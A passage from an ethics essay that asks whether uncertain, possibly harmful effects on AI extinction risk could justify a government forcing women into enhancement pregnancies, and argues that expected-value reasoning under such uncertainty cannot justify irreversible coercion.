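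The programme would only lower a 20% risk to 19.9%, so the high baseline doesn't raise the stakes of the programme. Curran gives much the same answer to readers who object that Arthur's risk was tiny to begin with. The complaints on behalf of the research are weak because the research changes the risk so little, and they would be just as weak if the risk had started out high.

### Forcing people when the effect might be harmful

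In the example so far, the programme can only lower the risk. Enhancement might also raise it, so suppose that the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 50 basis points and a 40% chance of raising it by 50, which gives the same average reduction of 10 basis points.

The expected benefit is still 83 lives per infringement, but the programme now has a 3 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity and a 2 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. If the threshold for outweighing the right is 1,000 lives per infringement, the programme can't meet it whatever the evidence, because even a guaranteed risk reduction of 50 basis points would save only 415. If the threshold is 50 lives, whether the programme outweighs the right depends on how likely it is to help.

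| Chance that the programme helps | Expected reduction in risk, in basis points | Expected lives per infringement | With a threshold of 50 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | The right stands |
| 56% | 6 | 49.8 | The right stands |
| 57% | 7 | 58 | The right gives way |
| 60% | 10 | 83 | The right gives way |
| 70% | 20 | 166 | The right gives way |

A donor who can't tell a 56% chance from a 57% chance can reasonably act on a best guess, because the donor risks only a wasted donation. A government acting on its best guess would be doing something serious and certain to people who object. Criminal courts don't convict a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty, even though acquitting all such defendants frees more guilty people than innocent ones. A reasonable rule for compulsory enhancement would require the benefit to exceed the threshold across the whole range of credible estimates.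 If those estimates run from 50% to 70%, the programme fails this test even with a threshold of one life.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is little data on efforts to influence the far future, and that it is uncomfortable to guide important decisions with numbers picked somewhat arbitrarily. They reply that the long-run effects of handing out bed nets are just as unclear. That is a fair answer to a donor who prefers bed nets because their effects seem certain, but it doesn't help a government justify coercion, because bed net charities don't force anyone to use the nets.

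The risk to everyone else raises a further difficulty because, under Huemer's formula, a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing 8.3 billion people could count as 16.6 million killings. If each killing counted as heavily as the loss of 1,000 lives, the programme would be wrong even if every woman had volunteered. Almost any attempt to reduce the risk of extinction would also be wrong if it had a small chance of backfiring, which seems much too strict. One way out comes from an outline by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2008), which would allow a person's risks to be weighed against benefits to that person, but not against benefits to others. Each of us would face a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the programme and a 3 in 1,000 chance of surviving because of it, and we might accept an operation with those odds. The forced pregnancies could not be offset in this way, because they mainly benefit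 other people.

Requiring good evidence before using force can lead to deaths. At the start of an epidemic, a government may have to quarantine travellers before anyone knows how the disease spreads. But quarantine is more likely to slow an infection than to speed it up, and officials can let people out when they learn more. By contrast, nobody can undo a forced pregnancy, and the child would be an adult before researchers had much idea whether people like them made AI safer.

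Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a philanthropist who can't tell which project would help should consider paying for research to find out. For enhancement, some of the evidence could come from the children of parents who volunteer. The oldest of these children would turn twenty in the late 2040s. A government that forced women to take part before then would not know whether the programme raised or lowered the risk of extinction.
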